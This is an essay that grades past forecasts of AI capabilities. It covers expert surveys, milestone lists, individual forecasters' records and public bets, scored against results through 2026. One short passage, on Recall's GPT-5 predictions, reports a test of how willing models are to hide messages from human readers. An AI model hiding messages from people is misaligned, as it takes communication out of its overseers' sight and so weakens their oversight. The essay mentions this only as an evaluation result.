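People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later. The later group averaged slightly higher (0.059 against −0.014, with individual scores running from about −6 to 2), but the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The comparison also lacks real sceptics, since 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think those scores mean little for human-level AI, so there's no strong reason to expect the two groups to differ.

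The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026, again asking about benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. They closed the new survey on 25 January, and the forecasts can't be scored fairly until the year is over.

### The experts' short-range forecasts

The largest continuing source of forecasts is a panel of 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They also put the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

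AI progress has already been faster than some of the panel's forecasts. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

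A reader's comment makes this jump less dramatic, since the test set had only 15 hard problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 16% of the time, so part of the jump may be luck. The forecast was still too low, because it is judged against the score the model actually got.

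In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict METR's measure of how long a task, timed by how long it takes a person, a model can complete 80% of the time. The best model at the time could handle tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours. Most of the growth predicted by December had therefore happened before the survey ended.

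Panellists have noticed how fast AI is advancing and raised their forecasts of its importance. On a scale of technological importance where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to the Industrial Revolution, experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. This looks like a sensible response to their earlier misses, but nobody will be able to score these forecasts because technological importance has no agreed measure.

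### Milestones instead of scores

The best record of what experts expected AI to be able to do comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In 2016 she asked 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and composing a hit song. In 2022 she asked the same questions of a mostly new group, again chosen from people who had published at two leading conferences.

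The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded both surveys in 2023 with the help of judges. Here are the median forecasts for some of the milestones. The entries for theorems and laundry bring his grading up to date:

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
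| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | mid-2021 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By September 2026 |

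In 2023 the first survey looked very accurate. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the 2016 experts had predicted and six that came later, and only one result fell outside their 90% ranges. The exception was the video game Angry Birds, where they had been almost sure that AI would beat people by then. But Planned Obsolescence observes that language and programming advanced faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. These errors cancelled out in the count, so the even split doesn't mean the experts could reliably predict when a particular ability would appear.

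The mathematics forecast has since become the worst of them. OpenAI's proof of a version of Navier–Stokes came 40 years before the date the 2016 experts predicted and 11 years before the date the 2022 experts predicted. The 2016 laundry forecast was already more than five years too early by December 2026, when robots still had difficulty with a single towel.

The 2022 forecasts looked bad almost at once. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey ended, and the judges ruled that it met five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. The survey also included three milestones that AI had already reached, which Grace had kept so that the two surveys would match. The experts' forecast for poker was eight years later than the actual date. Some may have assumed that the survey wouldn't ask about an existing ability and reinterpreted the question accordingly,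 but that doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT met.

Alexander found that nine of the 2022 milestones had come early and none late. This is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems, because every median they gave was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late when he graded the survey in 2023. Lehmann measured the same bias towards early answers on Metaculus. The experts' ranges are better evidence, because eight of the nine milestones came when the experts gave them less than a 10% chance of having happened. If all 32 milestones had a chance just under 10%, we would expect about three to have happened by then.

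The experts were also poor at predicting the order in which milestones would arrive. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2. In 2022 they expected Angry Birds to be the first milestone reached, but AI still hadn't beaten it when he wrote. This matters more than the errors in dates, because a general speed-up can explain why everything came early but not why the order was wrong.

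Grace's surveys also give reason to doubt that the experts had firm views. In 2016, the median answer was 2061 when she asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2138 when she asked about every occupation. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years into the future that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away.

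Experienced forecasters did better than a simple rule, but their advantage was smaller on AI questions than on questions overall. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes/no questions on Metaculus. The site's forecasts beat a formula based on how often something had happened before by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Some of the AI questions were about business decisions, such as whether Google would offer outside access to a language model by April, so they test knowledge of companies more than knowledge of model abilities.

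### What people expected of GPT-5

By far the largest crowd overestimated GPT-5. Recall, an online platform that collects tests of AI models from its users, asked them to predict how the model would perform before its results were public. Recall's *When 159,973 Humans Predicted AI's Future* counts 7.8 million predictions. On average, users expected GPT-5 to win about 72% of its comparisons, but it won about 66%.

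Recall gives a 95% interval of 72.1% to 72.7% for the expected win rate. The interval is narrow because there were millions of predictions, but they were all about one model and covered only the eight skills the site lists, among them JavaScript coding, summarising documents, persuasion and avoiding em dashes when told to. The crowd's forecasts were therefore tested on only eight results.

The largest error was on deception, where users expected GPT-5 to win 72% of the challenges and it won 24.4%. If the eight skills counted equally, this error of almost 48 points would add about 6 points to the crowd's average, nearly all of the overall gap. On that assumption, the crowd's average for the other seven skills was within a point of the actual average, although Recall describes a general tendency to overestimate.

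The deception test measured how willing a model was to hide messages from human readers. A very capable model might refuse, so the users may have judged GPT-5's abilities correctly but misjudged what OpenAI had trained it to do. People forecasting dangerous abilities need to distinguish a model's ability from its willingness.

Anyone could join, and Recall had an obvious interest in presenting its crowd and its tests as important. The users predicted GPT-5's ethical boundaries well, but that is also a question about training. Overall, the exercise is better evidence of what people believed about GPT-5 than of whether they can foresee a new ability.

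### A Millennium Prize Problem

The expert panel's most striking forecast was about mathematics. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the probability that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or substantially help to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that all three groups gave similar answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also worked on the study, gives his own:

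| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 80% |

OpenAI published its agents' Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after the survey closed. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

The forecasts were therefore far too low, but the question's wording makes it hard to say by how much. The question resolves on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. If people did part of the work, most members of a five-mathematician panel must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Many forecasters assumed that the institute would apply its prize rules, which require a two-year wait after publication. Mayland reasoned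 that a yes by the end of 2027 would need a publication by the end of 2025, and put his probability "almost to zero".

On that reading he may still be right, because no proof first published in late 2026 can satisfy the prize rules before late 2028. The International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but noted that the rules date from before AI. If a plain statement that the problem is solved is enough, the answer for 2027 could be yes, and Mayland's 2% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.96. If the prize rules apply, the same forecast would get an almost perfect 0.0004, but neither score would measure how well he foresaw what AI could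 do.

The forecasts for 2040 are a better guide to what people believed about AI, because a two-year delay for checking hardly matters over fifteen years. Yet the median was only 60%, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. Many of the doubters wrote that these problems need deep new ideas that language models can't produce. One mathematician judged that current systems could apply known techniques but couldn't do this kind of creative work at all. The Navier–Stokes proof built on a published method, so known techniques reached further than that mathematician thought.

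Many of the optimists relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and that the world would see the result in a year or a year and a half. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, since the proof came after about twenty months. But it came from OpenAI, so anyone who relied on his remark to predict which system would be first would have been wrong.

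Mayland called the remark the biggest factor in his forecast and was surprised that others hadn't given it more weight. His 40% for 2030 was about twice the median of both the experts and the other superforecasters. The 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which has stricter rules on independence and publication, were also more cautious than Mayland. Their median was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030.

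### A vote about the state of AI in 2030

The panel's first survey came closest to covering everyday abilities. Murphy and colleagues described three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can plan and book a family holiday and write a respectable short story, and household robots can handle a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the moderate one, AI can rearrange the holiday when a flight is late, and robots can manage any American home. In the rapid one, a single AI can write a prize-worthy novel, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts.

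The researchers first reported that the average expert gave the rapid world a 23% chance. In fact they had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each world in a vote in December 2030. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the difference matters. Suppose that a person thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of panellists to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Their best estimate of the vote is then

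0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

So someone who predicts a 36% vote may believe the chance is 23%, and a reader can't work out the second number from the first. At least one superforecaster admitted to answering the wrong question, and titotal suspects that many others did too. The institute corrected its wording but defended the vote as a way to score opinions on questions with no objective answer. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that the criticism doesn't much affect the five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, but titotal's remedy is better, which is to ask for the probability directly and then ask about the vote as well.

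Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that the slow world was far too advanced to be the lowest option. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. Parts of that world look closer now. Figure released its dishwasher video in January 2026, two months after the panel's report. AI has already gone beyond the slow world in mathematics, since systems in that world rarely find new solutions to difficult problems.

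These descriptions are much closer to an ability like planning a party than any benchmark is, but each world combines a dozen abilities. In 2030, AI may be able to write the novel while robots are still far from coping with an unfamiliar kitchen. The panellists would then have to vote for whichever world fits best overall, and their votes wouldn't record who had expected the novel to come first.

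## What the records of named forecasters show

In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, published a list of forecasts about individual abilities on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Each forecast can succeed or fail separately, which avoids the main problem with the panel's three worlds. The list is a better test than most records of whether one person can predict qualitative abilities, because she wrote down both the tasks and the probabilities in advance.

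### Ajeya Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

Cotra chose five kinds of task and wrote an easier and a harder version of each. She was about 80% sure that AI would be able to do each easier task by 31 December 2026, and gave each harder one about a 20% chance. She reviewed all ten on Planned Obsolescence (2026), as things stood on 13 August:

| Task | Forecast | Cotra's verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon, or a game about as hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
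| Win at Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game, about as often as a top player | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a four-minute video with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that Cotra can't easily tell from those shown at festivals | 20% | Not yet |
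| Make a simple choose-your-own-adventure game with two hours of play | 80% | Probably done |
| Make a text game with ten hours of play that Cotra thinks as good as a named favourite | 20% | Not done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science | 20% | Ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

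In the review, Cotra calls a task "falsified" when AI has done it. This is confusing, because her forecast looks better when AI does a task she gave an 80% chance of being done. The word makes sense only if it refers to the claim that AI can't do the task.

Two of the successes are clear. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over months, and in June, Anthropic's Fable finished a remake of the game in about 50 hours. In July, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the olympiad, so they must have solved the hardest problem.

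The party is harder to judge because nobody seems to have run the test. Cotra used Fable and OpenAI's Sol to help with the grading. Fable's assessment was that an AI had probably organised such a party already without anyone publicising it, and Sol's was the opposite. Cotra leaned towards Sol's but settled on "unclear", because an agent might manage it if someone put in more effort and money than a child's party is worth. In January she had said that where a test would cost too much, she would rely on the judgement of friends who understand current AI. That is reasonable for a ten-hour game, but someone could test the party by giving an agent an email account, a budget and a guest list.

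Cotra's forecast about writing a paper is ambiguous for a different reason. The forecast said "write a paper", but she had been thinking mostly about the mathematics. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions in mathematics, with computer-checked proofs, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. In October OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated papers, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. It's hard to believe that none of them could get into a top journal, so by December "done" is the more natural verdict.

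Little has changed on the other tasks. The AI short film *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote and then lost its cinema screening after a backlash, according to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). But that entry is about films made with significant use of AI, which is very different from generating a film from one paragraph with no further human work. In late November, Understanding AI was still using a wedding as an example of something models might struggle to plan.

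#### The score

Each of Cotra's forecasts gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the likelier outcome happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Her average is therefore 0.04 plus 0.06 for every forecast that goes the wrong way. If the deadline had been 13 August, and the simple adventure game counts as done, the two most ambiguous tasks would give these scores:

| Party | Paper | Forecasts that went the wrong way | Average Brier score |
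|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Not done | 1 | 0.10 |
| Done | Done | 2 | 0.16 |
| Not done | Not done | 2 | 0.16 |
| Not done | Done | 3 | 0.22 |

Every row counts the four-minute video against Cotra, but each score falls by 0.06 if AI can make it by the end of the year. Each score rises by 0.06 if a strict judge rejects the adventure game. The final score could be anywhere from 0.04, the best possible with these probabilities, to 0.28, which is worse than saying 50% every time. A well-calibrated person who gives these probabilities should expect 0.16. The score depends more on four judgement calls than on what Cotra knew in January, and ten questions would have been too few to measure her skill anyway.

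Cotra herself concluded that AI was reaching the tasks 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She thought mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, playing and designing games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track.

That figure is hard to derive from the list. If AI's chance of completing each task stayed constant throughout the year, her probabilities imply that it should have done nearly four of the ten by mid-August. It had certainly done two, and at most five. The estimate must be based largely on how easily AI seemed to pass, especially in mathematics. A numerical forecast from the same January post supports her better. She had expected the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March this already looked clearly too low.

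Cotra gave all five easier tasks the same probability, so she didn't predict which kind of ability would come first. The differences have turned out to be large, as AI has probably done both mathematics tasks but may have done neither of the logistics tasks. She did make the safe prediction that AI would do the easier task in each pair first, and in no pair has AI done only the harder one.

She also points out that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too. Some people she respects had told her in January the list was somewhat too optimistic about AI. If they had written down their probabilities, comparing them with hers would have been more informative than her score alone.

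This careful record has a small inconsistency in its wording. The August review quotes the Slay the Spire task as matching a top player who has practised for 50 hours, but the January post doesn't give a number of hours. The change could affect the result in a closer case, but it doesn't here, because agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

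### AI 2027 and the essay that came before it

The AI Futures Project found the opposite error in its own forecasts. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate programming and then surpass people at everything during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed.

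That figure depends on how the authors combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gives between 58 and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer to use categories because seven of the 15 separate predictions are about computing power, and they care more about what AI can do with it. This is reasonable, but the choice can change the figure by up to 26 percentage points.

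The largest miss in *AI 2027* was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Its forecast for OSWorld, which tests computer use, was closer. It predicted a score of 65% in August. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% a few days later. *AI 2027* also predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.

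The forecasters judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. They had predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, and that few people would use them. OpenAI released such an agent in July 2025, showed it booking a trip, and struggled to get people to use it. The forecasters had also expected coding agents to work more like employees, taking instructions and making large changes on their own. This was broadly right, although people didn't give the agents instructions through office chat programs as much as the story had predicted.

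These verdicts are much weaker evidence than the 65% figure. The story has no criteria for judging whether phrases such as "impressive in theory" or "in practice unreliable" came true, and its authors graded it themselves. They admit that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. A reader also objected that they had not defined "frequently" in a prediction about how often companies would update their models.

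The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had tried the same method in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". An admiring summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* begins by declaring that he got it all right, then lists exceptions. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, by an outside reader, is more systematic. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) divides the chapters for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions:

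| Chapter | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of fully correct predictions falls from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third. The reader who judged the predictions spent only about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several verdicts after talking to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

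The three predictions that most impressed this reader were that AI revenue would repay training costs within about a year, that models wouldn't get much bigger in 2024, and that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10^25 operations. None of these was about AI's abilities, which the reader thought Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated.

The essay's best predictions about abilities are in the later chapters, which Kokotajlo discussed with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run for longer before answering. Models would write notes to themselves, and several would work together in what he called bureaucracies. He predicted that AI assistants would finally arrive in 2026. These are good forecasts of reasoning models and agents, and he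 could not have extrapolated them from any benchmark that existed in 2021.

He was wrong about how developers would train language models. He expected them to use games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, programming and web research. He also expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy in 2025. It did so in late 2022, though only against players who didn't know they were facing a machine. The wave of AI propaganda that he feared would split the internet largely did not appear.

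Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked himself what the obvious next step would be, and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. His account seems right. People returned to his 2021 essay partly because it had aged well, and nobody has collected the other stories written about AI that year. The essay shows that someone could foresee the general shape of these abilities four years ahead, but without the other stories we can't tell how often such attempts succeed.

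### A forecast for one model

Ryan Greenblatt made a much narrower prediction a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* (2025), his central guess was that GPT-5 would have a 50% time horizon of 2.75 hours on METR's tasks, meaning it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long.

He started from OpenAI's o3, which had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The recent trend was a doubling every four months, and o3 had come out about four months earlier, so extending the trend gave 3 hours. He lowered this a little, partly because of early reports about GPT-5 and a disappointing result from a rival model. He first wrote 3.5 hours because he had misremembered o3's figure, then corrected it.

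METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, or 2 hours 41 minutes without the failures it considered spurious. Converted to time at the trend's pace, Greenblatt's forecast was about a month too optimistic on the first figure and four days on the second. The trend line alone was further off on both, so his judgement improved on it, though one result can't show that it would again.

He had also said that a jump to more than 6 hours was plausible but unlikely, and that GPT-5 would be a decent amount better than o3 at programming without being far above trend. These forecasts helped people judge whether progress was speeding up, but they didn't identify any task that GPT-5 would be the first to do.

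### What two sceptics expected

In July 2021 nostalgebraist wrote down expectations for models larger than GPT-3, and published them that November in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nostalgebraist, 2021). The post expected these models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate all the routine language work that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, but they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little.

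From long experience with language models, nostalgebraist had noticed that larger ones wrote well for longer before making a mistake, but that their mistakes were just as senseless. In one GPT-3 sample, the wizard Dumbledore was killed and later appeared alive in a hospital wing. nostalgebraist therefore predicted that GPT-4 would still make such mistakes, but a little less often.

A commenter called janus disagreed, arguing, as the mirage paper did two years later, that on a task with many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can turn a useless model into a useful one. nostalgebraist replied that this argument was new to them. They had already updated the essay to note that some abilities did appear suddenly in early BIG-Bench results.

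The forecast about abstract reasoning looks badly wrong after the mathematical results of 2026, but it was about making text predictors bigger, and much of the later progress came from other kinds of training. In the comments, nostalgebraist described thinking as a game between a "babbler" that produces arguments and a "critic" that rejects most of them, and suspected that a language model would do better as one part of such a system. Systems that write thousands of flawed proofs and keep the one that a checker accepts look a lot like this. So nostalgebraist had a good idea of what was missing, but didn't predict that developers would supply it within five years. The essay can't be scored because it gives no dates or probabilities.

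Gary Marcus has made predictions that are easier to check. His bet with Miles Brundage, which the two describe in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, covers ten tasks. Four are things that ordinary adults might do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Two need expert skill: writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing prize-worthy books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

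Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. In an ordinary bet, these stakes would make sense for Brundage only if he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. But each man has promised to donate his sum whoever wins, so the bet decides only who chooses the charity. An early group of 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

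The rules favour Marcus, since he needs AI to fail at only three tasks. If AI can't write the books or the screenplays, Brundage needs it to succeed at all the other eight. The mathematical results of 2026 make the last two tasks look much more achievable than in 2024. But in August Cotra was still complaining about how poorly AI agents write.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year, graded this as correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, though she thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. This is a modest success for Marcus, because Brundage could have agreed with the prediction and still expected to win in 2027. Taylor thought Brundage's own prediction for 2025, that AI would become dangerous enough to cause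 a very serious incident, was probably wrong.

Marcus predicted that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". The prediction fits Figure's dishwasher video and the apartment-cleaning robot that people steered from miles away. A scorer would first have to decide how many robots in homes count as "very little".

### Two bets on mathematics

The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano is unusual because both stated probabilities. It came out of their search in late 2021 for something to bet on. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16% (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano gave under 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years.

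Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit, meaning that someone who had trusted them equally should then give his opinion twice the weight of Christiano's. If it didn't, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit. These amounts follow from their forecasts, because Yudkowsky's 16% chance of a gold was twice Christiano's 8%, while Christiano's 92% chance of no gold was only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano later added that neither had thought carefully about the question, so people could reasonably change their minds by less.

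Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that he would concede if someone credibly announced that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough problems for gold. OpenAI's and DeepMind's results met that condition, and the market resolved yes with his agreement.

Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought the result unlikely. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, and a forecast of 50% would have scored much better than either. One commenter in 2022 believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability higher than Yudkowsky's 16%. But experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 8.6% later that year, almost the same as Christiano's forecast.

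Christiano warned that with four attempts, AI would probably get at least one fairly easy exam, and that this accounted for most of the chance of gold. Something like this happened in 2025. The olympiad usually has two hard problems, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 exam had only one, which was exceptionally hard. No AI solved it. DeepMind's systems had solved the hardest problem of the 2024 olympiad, but not within the human time limit that the bet required. So Christiano was right that gold was more likely than solving the hardest problem, but he underestimated the speed of progress.

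The mathematician Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, made a more ambitious bet in March 2025. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, predicted that by March 2030 AI could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance and may use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt, who also decides who wins, gave odds of 3 to 1 against, which makes sense only if he puts the chance below 25%.

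Less than a year later, in February 2026, he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). Traders on Manifold were more cautious in April, when the market stood at 63%.

The evidence since then mostly favours Besiroglu. On 1 August Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI didn't report how many failed attempts it had also paid for, but Besiroglu's limit would cover fifty attempts at that price. The papers OpenAI released in October included number theory. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had found one of the results, which is related to the Riemann hypothesis, would instantly win a Fields Medal.

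The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself wouldn't satisfy the terms of the bet, because Alpöge guided Claude. In Li and Litt (2026), a September piece in *Daniel Litt*, Litt was still arguing that models struggle with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions, all of which can matter in a great paper. Still, the bet has more than three years left to run, and he already expects to lose it.

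Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett had previously bet against rapid progress on a list of milestones that included 90% on MATH, olympiad gold and a robot that could reliably empty a dishwasher, as Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes. One of them later admitted on Manifold that their timelines had been too long. They also hadn't noticed that past trends implied they would lose unless progress slowed a lot. Someone who remembered only the bet with Litt would think Besiroglu had always expected rapid progress.

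Other forecasters were slow to change their minds. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof came out, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

### Records without probabilities

Most people who predict AI's abilities in public don't state odds or make bets. In her review, Taylor graded twelve of their predictions about 2025. One, by Marcus, was right, one was partly right, and ten were wrong or probably wrong. Nine of those ten overestimated AI.

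The exception was Taylor's own. In 2023 she made up a puzzle that asks for 20 words in which certain words repeat two or three times in a row. She thought that models might learn to solve it but would probably still fail at a similar puzzle that people find easy. She marked this prediction wrong and says she underestimated reasoning models in particular.

Taylor collects whatever predictions she comes across, and she warns that people who make striking claims about next year tend to be those who expect a lot. Her review is good evidence that such claims are usually premature, but readers can infer little from it about what a typical expert believed. Her count of nine overestimates out of ten therefore need not contradict the surveys, in which experts expected too little.

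Only one of the twelve forecasts included a probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which gives a Brier score of 0.36. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human that year. His score is 0.30 if he meant 55% and 0.81 if he meant 90%.

The State of AI Report's 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses are a longer record, but few of the 69 predictions are about abilities. On a fairly strict count there are six:

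| Prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind teaches an AI to play StarCraft | 2019 | Hit |
| Agents that learn models of their world beat people in rich games | 2022 | Hit |
| An AI-generated song reaches the top of the charts | 2024 | Hit |
| Self-improving agents far surpass earlier results in a complex environment | 2024 | Miss |
| A major machine-learning conference or workshop accepts an AI-generated paper | 2025 | Hit |
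| Agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | 2026 | Partial hit |

Two of the six verdicts are generous, so the score of four hits is less impressive than it looks. The reason given for the verdict on games is that two systems had made "progress in this direction". The evidence given for the verdict on the song is one song that had already succeeded and another that reached number 27 in Germany. These reasons are published, so readers can disagree. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* independently reaches the same verdicts on some other predictions for 2025, such as the accepted paper and a slowdown in robot investment that never came.

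A record like this can show what kinds of mistakes forecasters make, though not whether their confidence was justified. The State of AI Report finds that its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training one model within a year, which was too early. Its predictions made up to 2024 did better on research (63%, with half credit for partial hits) than on investment or geopolitics (38% each). It also sometimes picked the right trend but the wrong company, as when it predicted that Apple would lead in running AI on people's own devices.

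### Who named a system

Few of these forecasters tried to say which system would be first:

| Forecaster | Predictions about abilities | Named a system? | Who graded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10 | No | Cotra, with two AI models |
| Authors of AI 2027 | About 6 passages | No, they invented a company | The authors |
| Kokotajlo in 2021 | Some of 35, with no separate count | Not in the passages that reviewers quote | An outside reader, then Kokotajlo in an interview |
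| Greenblatt | None, only a general measure | GPT-5 | METR, by measuring it |
| nostalgebraist | About 4 | GPT-4, in one of them | Nobody |
| Marcus and Brundage | 10 tasks in one bet | No | Taylor for 2025, a panel for 2027 |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano | 2 | No | Christiano, by conceding |
| Besiroglu and Litt | 1 | No | Litt, by 2030 |
| Taylor | 1 | No | Taylor |
| State of AI Report | About 6 of 69 | A DeepMind system, in one | The authors |

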